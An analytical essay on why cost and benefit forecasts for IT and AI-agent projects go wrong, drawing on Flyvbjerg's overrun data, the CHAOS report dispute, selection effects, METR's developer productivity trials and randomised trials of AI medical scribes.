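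Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns spread between connected parts of a system. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of them linked to others. In each project, one component overran by a random amount, and every component that depended on it overran by the same amount. The resulting costs followed a power law only above about 29 times the budget. On average, about 18% of the 5,000 simulated projects exceeded that level, compared with about 0.3% on the curve for real projects. The simulation shows that links between components can produce a fat tail, but nobody has checked whether they do so in real projects. If the explanation is right, the riskiest part of an agent project is probably its connection to the company's other systems, because a fault there can force changes in several of them.

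In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues review four older explanations for that risk: IT is an immature field, software is intangible, goals are vague, and the people affected resist. Their data neither prove nor refute these. They add two more explanations, custom-built designs and hasty decisions. The first fits poorly with the public-sector data, in which 18% of custom software projects were outliers, compared with 24 to 26% of standard software projects. Buying an agent off the shelf may therefore offer less protection from extreme overruns than it seems to. Managers' belief that their project is unique may also matter, and *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) examines it in 219 IT projects.

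Project length is the more encouraging factor for agents, because a company can often build one in months. In the public-sector data, each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average overrun.

### What the records leave out

The 2022 data contain no terminated projects, because organisations rarely record a final result for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the figures worse. This is almost certainly true of returns, but a project stopped early may well have spent less than its budget. In 1996 two British public bodies awarded a £1 billion contract for a new way to pay benefits through 20,000 post offices. They abandoned the project in 1999 with the software unfinished. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, the latest forecast at that point was a 30% overrun. The resulting cost ratio of 1.3 looks mild, but it does not show that the benefits agency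 never received the system it had ordered.

Companies volunteered their data, and only 8% of those approached took part. The researchers expect that firms willing to share records also manage projects better, so overruns elsewhere may be larger. The government half of the sample is a partial check because agencies had to disclose their records. The tails of the two halves did not differ significantly (p = 0.648). The mean was 2.1 for public projects and 1.4 for private ones, but fat tails make comparisons of means unreliable.

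The cost figures also exclude maintenance and operation. This matters especially for agents, because a company pays model fees and pays staff to check the output for as long as it uses the agent. Suppose an agent costs £50,000 to build and £60,000 a year to run for three years. Building it accounts for 22% of the £230,000 total. The IT records can help forecast that part, but they contain no data on the other 78%, which could go over budget every month if the agent needs more model calls or more checking than planned.

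### The dispute over overrun statistics

The best-known figure on IT overruns, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much less reliable. It comes from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American research company, which also put the success rate of IT projects at 16%. Most academic papers that assert a "software crisis" cite this study, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

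Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could not find a definition of Standish's 189% average cost overrun. Standish's publications described the figure in three incompatible ways: as the overrun of the projects that missed a target, as the overrun of those and the cancelled projects together, and as the final cost relative to the estimate, which would make the overrun only 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown, they got about 89%. The sample was also skewed, because Standish had asked IT executives to share "failure stories". When they asked how it had chosen its projects, Standish replied that answering would be like giving away its business for free.

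Three other surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found average overruns of 33 or 34%. These figures are uncertain too, since Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the 1984 survey's average as 67%. The CHAOS figure did practical harm because people used it as a benchmark. One report excused a 146% overrun on the grounds that the industry average was 189%.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef criticised the Chaos Report's definition of success as one-sided and based only on whether a project met its estimates of cost, time and functionality. They also argued that managers who steer by it have an incentive to make bad estimates. When Eveleens and Verhoef applied the report's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, the results did not match what had happened in those projects.

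Standish has defended its work. According to InfoQ, its founder Jim Johnson was concerned when the average overrun fell from 189% to 142% in two years while the share of failed projects rose from 31% to 40%, and held back the 1996 survey to investigate. *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects*, a later paper by Johnson and Mulder, cites a database of more than 50,000 projects. But a larger sample does not remove a bias in how people chose the projects, as Jørgensen and Moløkken had already warned.

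The construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui raised the same question of selection about Flyvbjerg's work on transport projects. They objected that his original sample of 258 projects did not represent the whole population. They also argued that he should have measured overruns from the budget at contract signing, not from the earlier budget at the decision to build, which makes overruns look larger.

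Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that measuring overruns from the contract budget shows how well builders keep to their price, while measuring from the earlier budget shows how well informed the people who approved the project were. This is convincing, and a company deciding whether to approve an agent needs the earlier figure. They agreed that their sample was unrepresentative and said they had pointed this out in 2002. They think it understates overruns, because well-run organisations keep better records and managers with bad results have reason to withhold them. That is plausible but has not been measured, and the CHAOS report shows that selection can also overstate overruns.

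Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, answered that the conclusions still rested on artefacts of method. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because organisations often share project data only under confidentiality agreements, and this is probably true of the IT data too. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues published their definitions, sources and known gaps, which Standish had not done, but the evidence for a power law in IT costs comes from this one group of researchers. In their 2022 paper, they call for their findings to be tested on other datasets of similar size.

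### What the same bias would mean on cost

If the costs of building agents behave like those of other IT projects, most business cases will be about right and a few will be badly wrong. For each probability, the table gives the cost ratio that a project has that chance of not exceeding. The 80% figure is based on the 2025 data, in which 18% of projects went more than 50% over budget, and the figures from 90% upwards come from the 2022 curve. The last column shows the actual return on a project with a forecast return of 100%, assuming that it delivers all its forecast benefits and that the ratio applies to all its costs.

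| Probability of not exceeding | Cost ratio | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 80% | just under 1.5 | about 35% |
| 90% | 2.1 | −5% |
| 95% | 3.6 | −44% |
| 99% | 12.3 | −84% |

A manager who raised every estimate by the mean overrun of 80% would budget too much for most projects and still too little for more than one in ten. The typical estimate needs no correction, whereas in the old British rail class even a P50 budget needed an uplift of 40%.

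The tail matters more for larger projects. If a £10,000 trial costs ten times its budget, the overrun is £90,000, which most large companies could absorb. The same ratio on a £5 million system adds £45 million.

A spending limit handles such a tail better than a larger budget does. If a company decides in advance to stop any agent project that reaches twice its estimated cost, and does so, it cannot lose more than that amount on a project. Based on the 2022 figures, it would stop about one project in ten. Some of these would have finished just above the limit and paid for themselves, so the company would lose their benefits.

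## Why benefits fall short of forecasts

The typical IT project finishes on budget, so when its return falls short, the cause is usually lower benefits than forecast. Researchers have much less data on benefits than on costs, and most of the benefit data comes from transport projects, where they count passengers and vehicles.

### Traffic on new roads and railways

Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, compared forecast and actual traffic on 208 projects in 14 countries. On average, railways carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, and roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. Road forecasts were about equally likely to be too high or too low, but half of them missed by more than 20%. Accuracy did not improve over the 30 years of data.

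*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) reports smaller average shortfalls from a larger dataset, with benefit ratios of 0.66 for rail and 0.96 for roads. Across all infrastructure types, the average is 0.94 weighted and 0.83 unweighted. Flyvbjerg and Bester do not explain the weights, so it is hard to know which average to prefer.

Forecasts seem to be less accurate for new things. In *Forecasts*, Nicolaisen, Ambrasaite and Salling (2012) found that upgraded motorways in Scandinavia and Britain carried an average of 2% more traffic than forecast, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Bridges, tunnels and similar fixed links carried 28% more, with a standard deviation of 66. For new industrial technology, the errors were in the opposite direction. The Rand Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that a year after start-up about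 half produced less than 75% of their design capacity and a quarter produced less than 50%. An agent that takes on work no software has done before is probably more like these plants than like an upgraded motorway.

All the transport figures measure use, which is only part of a benefit. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the data cover demand in the first year of operation. The data give the error in the benefit forecast only if benefits are proportional to use and use stays at its first-year level. For an agent, use corresponds to the number of tasks multiplied by the share that goes through the agent. The transport ratios therefore do not measure errors in the time saved per task or in the share of that time that becomes money, and an agent's forecast can also be wrong about these.

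A project whose benefits fall short of the forecast can still be worthwhile. In unweighted averages, infrastructure projects cost 1.43 times their forecast and deliver 0.83 times their forecast benefits. A project with these errors breaks even if its planners forecast benefits of 1.72 times its costs. Välilä simulated 1,000 projects with these errors and a life of 25 years, and 87.5% of them were still worth building. A company that replaces its AI agent after three years has much less time to recover from a poor start.

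### Value delivered by IT projects

The best-known IT figure comes from McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, based on research with the University of Oxford. The research covered more than 5,400 IT projects, according to McKinsey. Projects with initial budgets above $15 million delivered 56% less value than predicted, a benefit ratio of 0.44.

The 56% shortfall is a poor guide for agents because it mixes very different projects. Statista's *Average benefits shortfall of large information technology (IT) projects* gives 17% for software, apparently counting only projects that ran late. Gainesville Biz Report's *McKinsey & Company*, a second-hand summary, gives the same figure for software and 133% for non-software projects. A shortfall above 100% means the projects left their owners worse off even before counting costs.

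These figures are hard to reconcile. Benefit shortfalls of 17% for software projects and 133% for the rest average 56% only if about two thirds of the projects were software. But the summary's overruns of 66% for software and 43% for the rest average McKinsey's 45% only if about one project in ten was software. The benefit average probably uses a different set of projects or different weights.

Later research by McKinsey and Oxford Global Projects covered more than 6,000 IT projects completed between 2001 and 2017. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that one in 200 delivered its intended benefits on time and within budget. This test is very strict, since a project that finishes a week late fails it, and it does not measure the size of benefit shortfalls.

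The median benefit ratio of the 211 IT projects was 1, but one in five got 15% or less of the forecast benefit. If the other four fifths met their forecasts on average, the mean shortfall would be at least 17%. Benefits then resemble costs, in that a typical project comes close to its forecast and a minority miss theirs by a wide margin.

### Why the record is thin

Benefit data are scarcer than cost data because invoices already record a project's costs, while its benefits are recorded only if someone measures conditions before the project and again afterward. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both kinds of data for only 327 of their 2,062 projects, and they rejected half of the benefit data they found.

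In the doctoral thesis *Forecasts*, Nicolaisen (2012) describes reliable data as incredibly difficult to obtain. Many project documents did not name the year the forecast was for, and often nobody had counted traffic in the opening year. Time savings are the largest benefit in most transport appraisals, but Nicolaisen and colleagues found that planners have no information on whether these savings occur.

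Those who hold the data may also choose what to release. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that a project often has several estimates and several calculations of its final result, so managers can supply the most flattering pair. This could explain a median benefit ratio of exactly 1. If most forecasts were too high, the median should be below 1, unless organisations mainly measure their successes or redefine the benefit to match what they got.

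### Optimism and misrepresentation

Forecasters with optimism bias believe their own forecasts, so the bias should shrink when they learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. Most evidence for the bias comes from simple settings. In one experiment, psychology students took 55 days to finish their theses, 22 more than they had predicted.

Flyvbjerg doubts that optimism explains much of the forecasting error in infrastructure, because professional forecasters would have noticed themselves making the same mistake for several decades. This argument is weak for benefits, because forecasters can learn only from results they see, and most planners never find out what benefits their projects produced. Honest optimists who get no feedback would probably also go thirty years without improving.

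Strategic misrepresentation should vary with what the forecaster stands to gain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain it through a chain of principals and agents, in which one party engages another to act for it. A local government that wants state money for a tunnel knows more about the project than the state does and competes with other applicants, so it gains by overstating the benefits. The analysts it hires want to be hired again. Some planners have said on the record that they deliberately underestimated costs to get projects approved, so misrepresentation does happen. Those admissions concern costs, however, and do not show how much of the average benefit shortfall misrepresentation causes.

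Toll roads offer a partial test, because investors' money depends on the traffic forecast. In a study of 104 toll roads that Nicolaisen and colleagues cite, traffic was 23% below forecast on average, whereas most of the large studies of free roads found more traffic than forecast. This pattern fits both strategic misrepresentation and optimism about drivers' willingness to pay. It would also arise without any bias if the company with the highest forecast tends to win the contract.

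### A shortfall without a biased forecaster

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that forecast errors can scatter around zero across all proposals and still be too favourable on average for those that get approved. A consistent shortfall can therefore come from honest errors, although Flyvbjerg argues that it must have another cause because honest errors would scatter around zero.

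Suppose a company has ten proposals for agents, and each of them would actually return 10%. Every team estimates its own return honestly. The estimates are right on average and follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The company approves the proposal with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages:

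*10 + 1.54 × 20 = 41%*

The winning project then returns 10%, about 31 points below its forecast, although no forecaster was biased. The winning estimate would be too low only if all ten estimates were too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The winner would appear to return 21% if there were two proposals and 55% if there were fifty.

In practice some proposals are better than others, which makes the shortfall smaller. If the true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 20 points around 10%, the winning estimate averages 54% and the project behind it returns 32%. The company is disappointed by 22 points but has still chosen a project three times as good as the average one. The honest forecast for the winner lies halfway between its estimate and the average, because half of the variation among the estimates is error. This is the same kind of correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed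 in 1979. (The factor is 0.5 and not the correlation of 0.71 because these estimates vary more than the results.)

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments and treated their published costs and benefits as true. They added random errors, then selected the 100 proposals with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects' benefits were overestimated by about 15%. At 50%, the overestimate was around 30%, or a ratio of actual to forecast benefits of about 0.77. The effect was stronger when a smaller share of proposals was approved and when the proposals were more alike.

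Selection on this scale could account for the 17% shortfall in software projects or the unweighted 0.83 for infrastructure. It is a much less convincing explanation for Flyvbjerg's railways, where the average forecast was 105.6% too high. It also cannot explain why roads get more traffic than planned, which suggests that forecasting models can themselves err in either direction.

The effect also depends on forecasts influencing decisions, and in public planning they sometimes don't. Nicolaisen found that officials often use appraisals to justify decisions they have already made. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that costs nearly always matter because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone writes a formal estimate. Their reply is persuasive for costs, but less so for an AI agent that the chief executive wanted from the start, since its business case had no competitors.

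Raising the required return after projects disappoint widens the gap between forecast and result, because the estimates that pass tend to be the most overoptimistic. The approved projects still do better on average, as long as the estimates contain some information about actual returns. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore reject Flyvbjerg's conclusion that such errors make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading.

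Their result assumes that forecasts are unbiased, and it may not hold if even one sponsor is dishonest. Suppose one of the ten proposals in the first example would only break even, but its sponsor adds 50 points to the estimate. The company would then choose the worst project about two times in three. Flyvbjerg's "survival of the un-fittest" applies to cases like this, where some sponsors exaggerate much more than others.

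### Data that would separate the explanations

The size of an average shortfall cannot reveal its cause, since all three explanations can produce the same number. Each of them does predict that the shortfall disappears under a different condition:

| Explanation | Forecasters get prompt, clear results | Forecasters gain nothing from approval | The company picks projects by lottery after the forecasts are in |
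|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Selection effect | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

The ideal data would therefore include forecasts and results for proposals that the company would normally reject. Rejected railways don't get built, so infrastructure researchers can't count their passengers and have to look for indirect evidence.

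Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest one such test that needs only completed projects. If selection is present and forecast errors are added to the true result, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turned out better. The test is less reliable for agents because their benefits are hard to measure. If a company measures a benefit as smaller than it was, the project looks both poor and overestimated, which produces the same pattern even without selection.

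Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, reduced the problem by following every project in Sweden's national plans from its first listing. The study covers costs, but its design would suit benefits too. It found that the government very rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, even when the cost estimate rises. This is a reason to forecast an agent's returns again after a pilot and to decide then whether to deploy it.

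Eliasson also cites Norwegian research in which outside review of early cost estimates sharply reduced overruns. Such review can remove optimism and discourage exaggeration, but it also makes estimates more precise, which leaves less room for a selection effect. Its success is a good reason to use it, but poor evidence about what caused the overruns. In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg tried to separate deception from delusion in 1,471 IT projects by where each project fell in the distribution of results. They attributed results below one threshold to politics and those above a higher one to managers' blindness to extreme risks. This method is indirect, since they inferred motives from the size of the errors.

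### Who forecasts for AI agents

The vendor, the sponsor inside the company and the staff who will use the agent all make forecasts about it, and they differ in what they gain and what they learn from the result.

A vendor profits from the sale and can see results from many customers. If it tracks those results, it should grow out of sincere optimism, so forecasts that stay far too high suggest strategic misrepresentation. A buyer can test for this by asking the vendor to tie part of its fee to the advertised saving. A vendor that advertises a 40% saving but will guarantee only 10% probably expects less than 40%, though some of the gap may be ordinary caution about an unfamiliar customer. A buyer who compares several vendors and picks the one with the highest forecast adds to the error through selection.

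An internal sponsor competes for a budget and may have only one or two earlier agent projects to learn from, so all three explanations apply. Selection is probably the strongest of them, because a large company may have dozens of possible uses for agents, with rough estimates and similar true returns. Eliasson and Fosgerau found the largest effect under these conditions. Sponsors may also start from the vendor's figure and adjust it too little. In one experiment, researchers randomly changed the listing price of a house by up to 11%. This significantly affected estate agents' valuations, though the estate agents insisted that it had not.

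A company can test experimentally why benefits fall short of forecasts, because a pilot of an agent costs far less than a railway. It could ask each sponsor for two forecasts, one for the business case and one that the people deciding on the budget will never see. If the business-case forecasts were consistently higher, that would indicate misrepresentation. The company could then choose a few pilots by lottery from all the proposals and compare their shortfalls with those of pilots chosen on their estimates. If the lottery pilots came close to their private forecasts and the others did not, selection would be the main cause.

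Users usually gain little when a deployment is approved, so large errors in their forecasts are more likely to be honest mistakes. Some may still overstate the agent's value because they like it, or understate it because they fear for their jobs. Users work with the agent every day, but they see how long a task takes with it and have to guess how long it would have taken without it.

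## Controlled trials that recorded a forecast first

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign the tool to some tasks or people and not others. The difference in average time between the two groups measures the tool's effect, which users otherwise have to guess. If participants also write down beforehand how much time they expect to save, the forecast and the result are in the same units and give a benefit ratio directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, done for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

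### Sixteen developers and a forecast with the wrong sign

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to their own project for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs and features that needed work and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor that includes an AI agent, with Claude models from early 2025. They could choose not to use AI, and made that choice in about one in six of the AI-allowed tasks that the researchers checked on video.

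The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the study, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% cut and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

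The developers' benefit ratio is −19 ÷ 24, or −0.79. A tool with a negative ratio loses money even if it is free. If METR had relied on the developers' own estimates afterwards, it would have calculated 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83, a modest shortfall. A company that evaluates an agent by asking its users could overestimate the benefit in the same way and keep paying for the agent.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times. To apply Kahneman and Tversky's correction to an agent's benefit, a company needs the correlation between forecast and actual time saved. If it used the correlation for task length, which is much easier to calculate, it would trust its benefit forecasts too much.

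Becker and colleagues used the task forecasts to improve their estimate. The raw difference in time between the two groups was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts. Correcting for that reduced the difference to 19%.

### Why everyone was wrong

The trial's design leaves optimism bias as the most likely of the three explanations for benefit shortfalls. Strategic misrepresentation is unlikely because the developers had no project to get approved and the experts earned more for being right. The coin flip came after the forecasts, so nobody could pick the tasks with the most flattering estimates. However, all the forecasters were predicting the same number, the effect of one generation of tools in one setting. One shared error can be an honest mistake about something new, and it would take several such trials to show that people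 are usually too optimistic.

Lobentanzer's review attributes the slowdown to developers spending more time reviewing and repairing the AI's code than they saved by not writing it. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, though they call this analysis speculative. The five include the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them and the AI's unreliability. Over-optimism is another, because a developer who expects AI to help will keep using it on tasks where it doesn't. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

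The result applies to developers who know a large codebase very well. Becker and colleagues expected that AI could save substantial time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better AI could speed up even these developers.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and the researchers' reasons for not trusting them. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

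The method depends on people agreeing to do half of their tasks without AI, and by then many refused. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

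METR (2026) therefore thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were likely saving more time in early 2026 than a year earlier. The trial provides little evidence of how much more. The same selection effect would bias a company's own pilot if staff could choose which work to include.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and put the overall time saving at 6%. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore contained some information about which tasks AI would help with, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a large difference. TFD also made a deliberately generous estimate that included the missing tasks and people, assuming that they made up half of the total and had savings near the top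 of the observed range. This gave an overall saving of 20%, still less than the first group of developers had forecast with much weaker tools.

### What 349 technical workers believed

METR also surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, but the project may hardly need it. A business case that multiplies the hours saved on such a dashboard by a salary would overstate the benefit.

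The respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first trial, which was running in March 2025, measured a slowdown. Both results can be true because the survey covered different people and a different quantity, but if the survey's answers are wrong, they err in the familiar direction of overestimating AI's benefit. METR would like to survey the same people again, though that would test the 2.5 forecast only against another self-report.

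There are other reasons to discount these answers. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

### A gain that people underestimated

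In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, participants underestimated the gain instead of overestimating it. Peng and colleagues recruited freelance developers to write the same small web server in JavaScript. Lobentanzer reports that those with Copilot finished 56% faster (with an interval from 21% to 89%), which is 1.6 times the roughly 35% gain that participants estimated. The 35% is a self-estimate and not a prior forecast, so it is comparable to the 20% that METR's developers reported afterwards. It is still a counterexample to the idea that people always overrate AI.

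The task probably explains much of the difference. The freelancers all did the same short, self-contained exercise, and Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen plenty of similar code in training. An agent that handles standard forms may be closer to the freelancers' case, while one that has to work inside a company's old and undocumented systems is closer to METR's.

People then used the Copilot result to forecast gains for other developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers came from a two-hour exercise with 95 developers, and that the largest field experiment found a gain roughly half as large. In that experiment, summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Cui and colleagues followed 4,867 developers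 at three organisations, and those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks.

The gain fell by more than half between the laboratory and the field once both figures are in the same unit. The laboratory figure measures time per task, and a developer who needs 56% less time can do 2.3 times as many tasks. The field figure measures tasks completed, and a developer who completes 26% more needs about 21% less time for each (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26). A company that put the laboratory figure in its business case and got the field result would have a benefit ratio of about 0.37 on time saved. Part of the gap arises because developers spend only part of their day writing code.

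### Effect sizes without a forecast

The field experiments show how much gains vary, but not whether anyone was too optimistic, because they recorded no forecasts. Developers with access to Copilot submitted 12.9 to 21.8% more code changes a week at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% more at Accenture. Lobentanzer notes that these estimates are imprecise and that many developers assigned to the tool didn't use it. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise the number of changes without any more work getting done, for example if developers split one change into two.

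Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support staff who got an AI assistant and found that productivity rose by 15% on average. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced staff gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. A company with experienced staff should therefore forecast a smaller gain than the average, even if it buys the same tool.

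### Minutes saved on medical notes

Medicine offers the clearest comparison between a vendor's figure and a randomised trial. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot* advertises a saving of five minutes per consultation. That figure comes from a survey of 879 clinicians who used Microsoft's scribe, DAX, so it is an average of what users believed they saved.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 238-physician randomised trial mentioned earlier, which compared DAX with a competing scribe, Nabla, and with no scribe. The trial used computer logs to measure time spent on notes. Over two months, Nabla users' time fell by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe. DAX users' time fell by 1.7%, which was not distinguishable from zero (the interval ran from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise).

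A typical note takes about five minutes in the studies that Lobentanzer reviews, so saving five minutes would mean physicians spent almost no time on it. The most favourable end of the DAX interval is a saving of 28 seconds per visit. If all of that saving came from the third of visits in which physicians used DAX, it would be about 84 seconds for each of those visits. Low use therefore explains part of the gap, but most of it would remain even with full use.

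Both scribes seemed to reduce burnout and workload, even though DAX saved no measurable time. These results need confirmation in larger trials, but a business case based only on time saved would leave out this benefit.

Other studies found somewhat larger savings, but none of them assigned scribes at random. In the largest, 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions had adopted a scribe. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the medical record system per eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw 0.49 more patients a week. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that documentation time alone fell by 16.0 minutes. This is more than the total reduction, so a little of the time apparently moved to other work in the same system.

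Extra appointments are more directly tied to money than minutes saved are. Microsoft links its claimed five-minute saving to 13 additional appointment slots per clinician per month. The five-institution study found 0.49 extra visits a week, or about 2.1 a month, which is 0.16 of Microsoft's figure. Slots can stay empty and the study covered more than one product, but this ratio is very close to the 0.15 obtained by dividing the 46 seconds measured in an earlier study of DAX by Microsoft's five minutes.

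### Perceived and measured savings

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compared how much time physicians at the University of California, San Francisco thought they had saved with what the record system's logs showed. Of the 252 who answered the survey, 86.5% thought the scribe had cut their documentation time. Their answers weren't significantly associated with the measured change in their time. Physicians whose time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant cut, compared with 42.5% for those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

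Lobentanzer overstates the similarity by describing this as a replication of METR's finding. Documentation time at UCSF fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, so the physicians as a group were right about the direction, but individual physicians couldn't tell how much time they had saved. The whole fall can't be attributed to the scribe, because the study had no control group and the physicians had chosen to adopt the tool. Adler-Milstein and colleagues estimate that each additional 10% of visits with the scribe cut documentation time by about half a minute per scheduled hour. At the average use of 58.7%, that accounts for 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes.

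*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a single medical group that showed the same gap. Most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but logs showed 13.6 minutes saved a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The logs covered only heavy users, who probably saved the most.

Most of the time savings at UCSF went to physicians who had been slow at documentation. A hospital that gives scribes to such physicians first should get a better return than one that gives scribes to everybody, but its first results would be a poor forecast for the rest of the staff.

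A second study at UCSF measured revenue directly, which few studies do, and found an association between scribes and higher revenue per physician. The physicians were again voluntary early adopters, and the researchers don't know whether these physicians did more work or only billed more completely for the same work.

### Putting the ratios side by side

| Expectation | Expected | Measured | Ratio |
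|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developers, time per task | 24% less | 19% more | −0.79 |
| Economists, same trial | 39% less | 19% more | −0.49 |
| Copilot users, one exercise (self-estimate) | 35% gain | 56% gain | 1.6 |
| Microsoft, minutes saved per visit | 5 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Microsoft, extra appointments per month | 13 | 2.1 | 0.16 |

Only the first two rows use forecasts recorded before a trial, and both are compared with the same result. The ratio is also misleading when the result is negative. The economists' forecast was further from the result than the developers', but their ratio is closer to zero because it is divided by a larger forecast. The gap in percentage points is a better measure in such cases, and it was 43 for the developers and 58 for the economists.

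Lobentanzer reviewed much of this evidence in February 2026 and concluded that expectations for agentic AI systematically exceed results. The review also covers software that supports medical decisions. Epic, a medical records company, reported that its model for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, which is at most half the advantage over chance that Epic reported. IBM reported that Watson agreed with a panel of cancer doctors in up to 96% of lung cancer cases, while a Korean study found agreement in 48.9% of colon cancer cases. This comparison is weaker because the two figures cover different cancers.

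"Systematically" is too strong, because Lobentanzer's own evidence includes the Copilot trial, in which participants expected too little. The review does not describe how its cases were selected. It ends by recommending structured planning frameworks, and Lobentanzer designed one of these, *The Agentic Automation Canvas*. Most of the tools in the review aren't agents. The sepsis model calculates a risk score, and a scribe drafts one document for a physician to correct. The review's best-supported claim is the narrower one that laboratory results and vendors' figures are poor forecasts of what a tool will do in ordinary work.

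### Trials of agents in 2026

METR's second developer trial is the nearest thing to a controlled test of agents with recorded forecasts, but METR does not trust it. Finding people who will work without AI is hard and will probably get harder as the tools improve. In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same language model training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

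Participants had no reason to refuse because none of them had to give up AI. However, the pilot therefore measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all. It also covers a single task with an obvious measure of success, and participants with a clear target may do better than they would in ordinary work. A company could use this design to test a new agent against the software it already uses, and ask for forecasts first.

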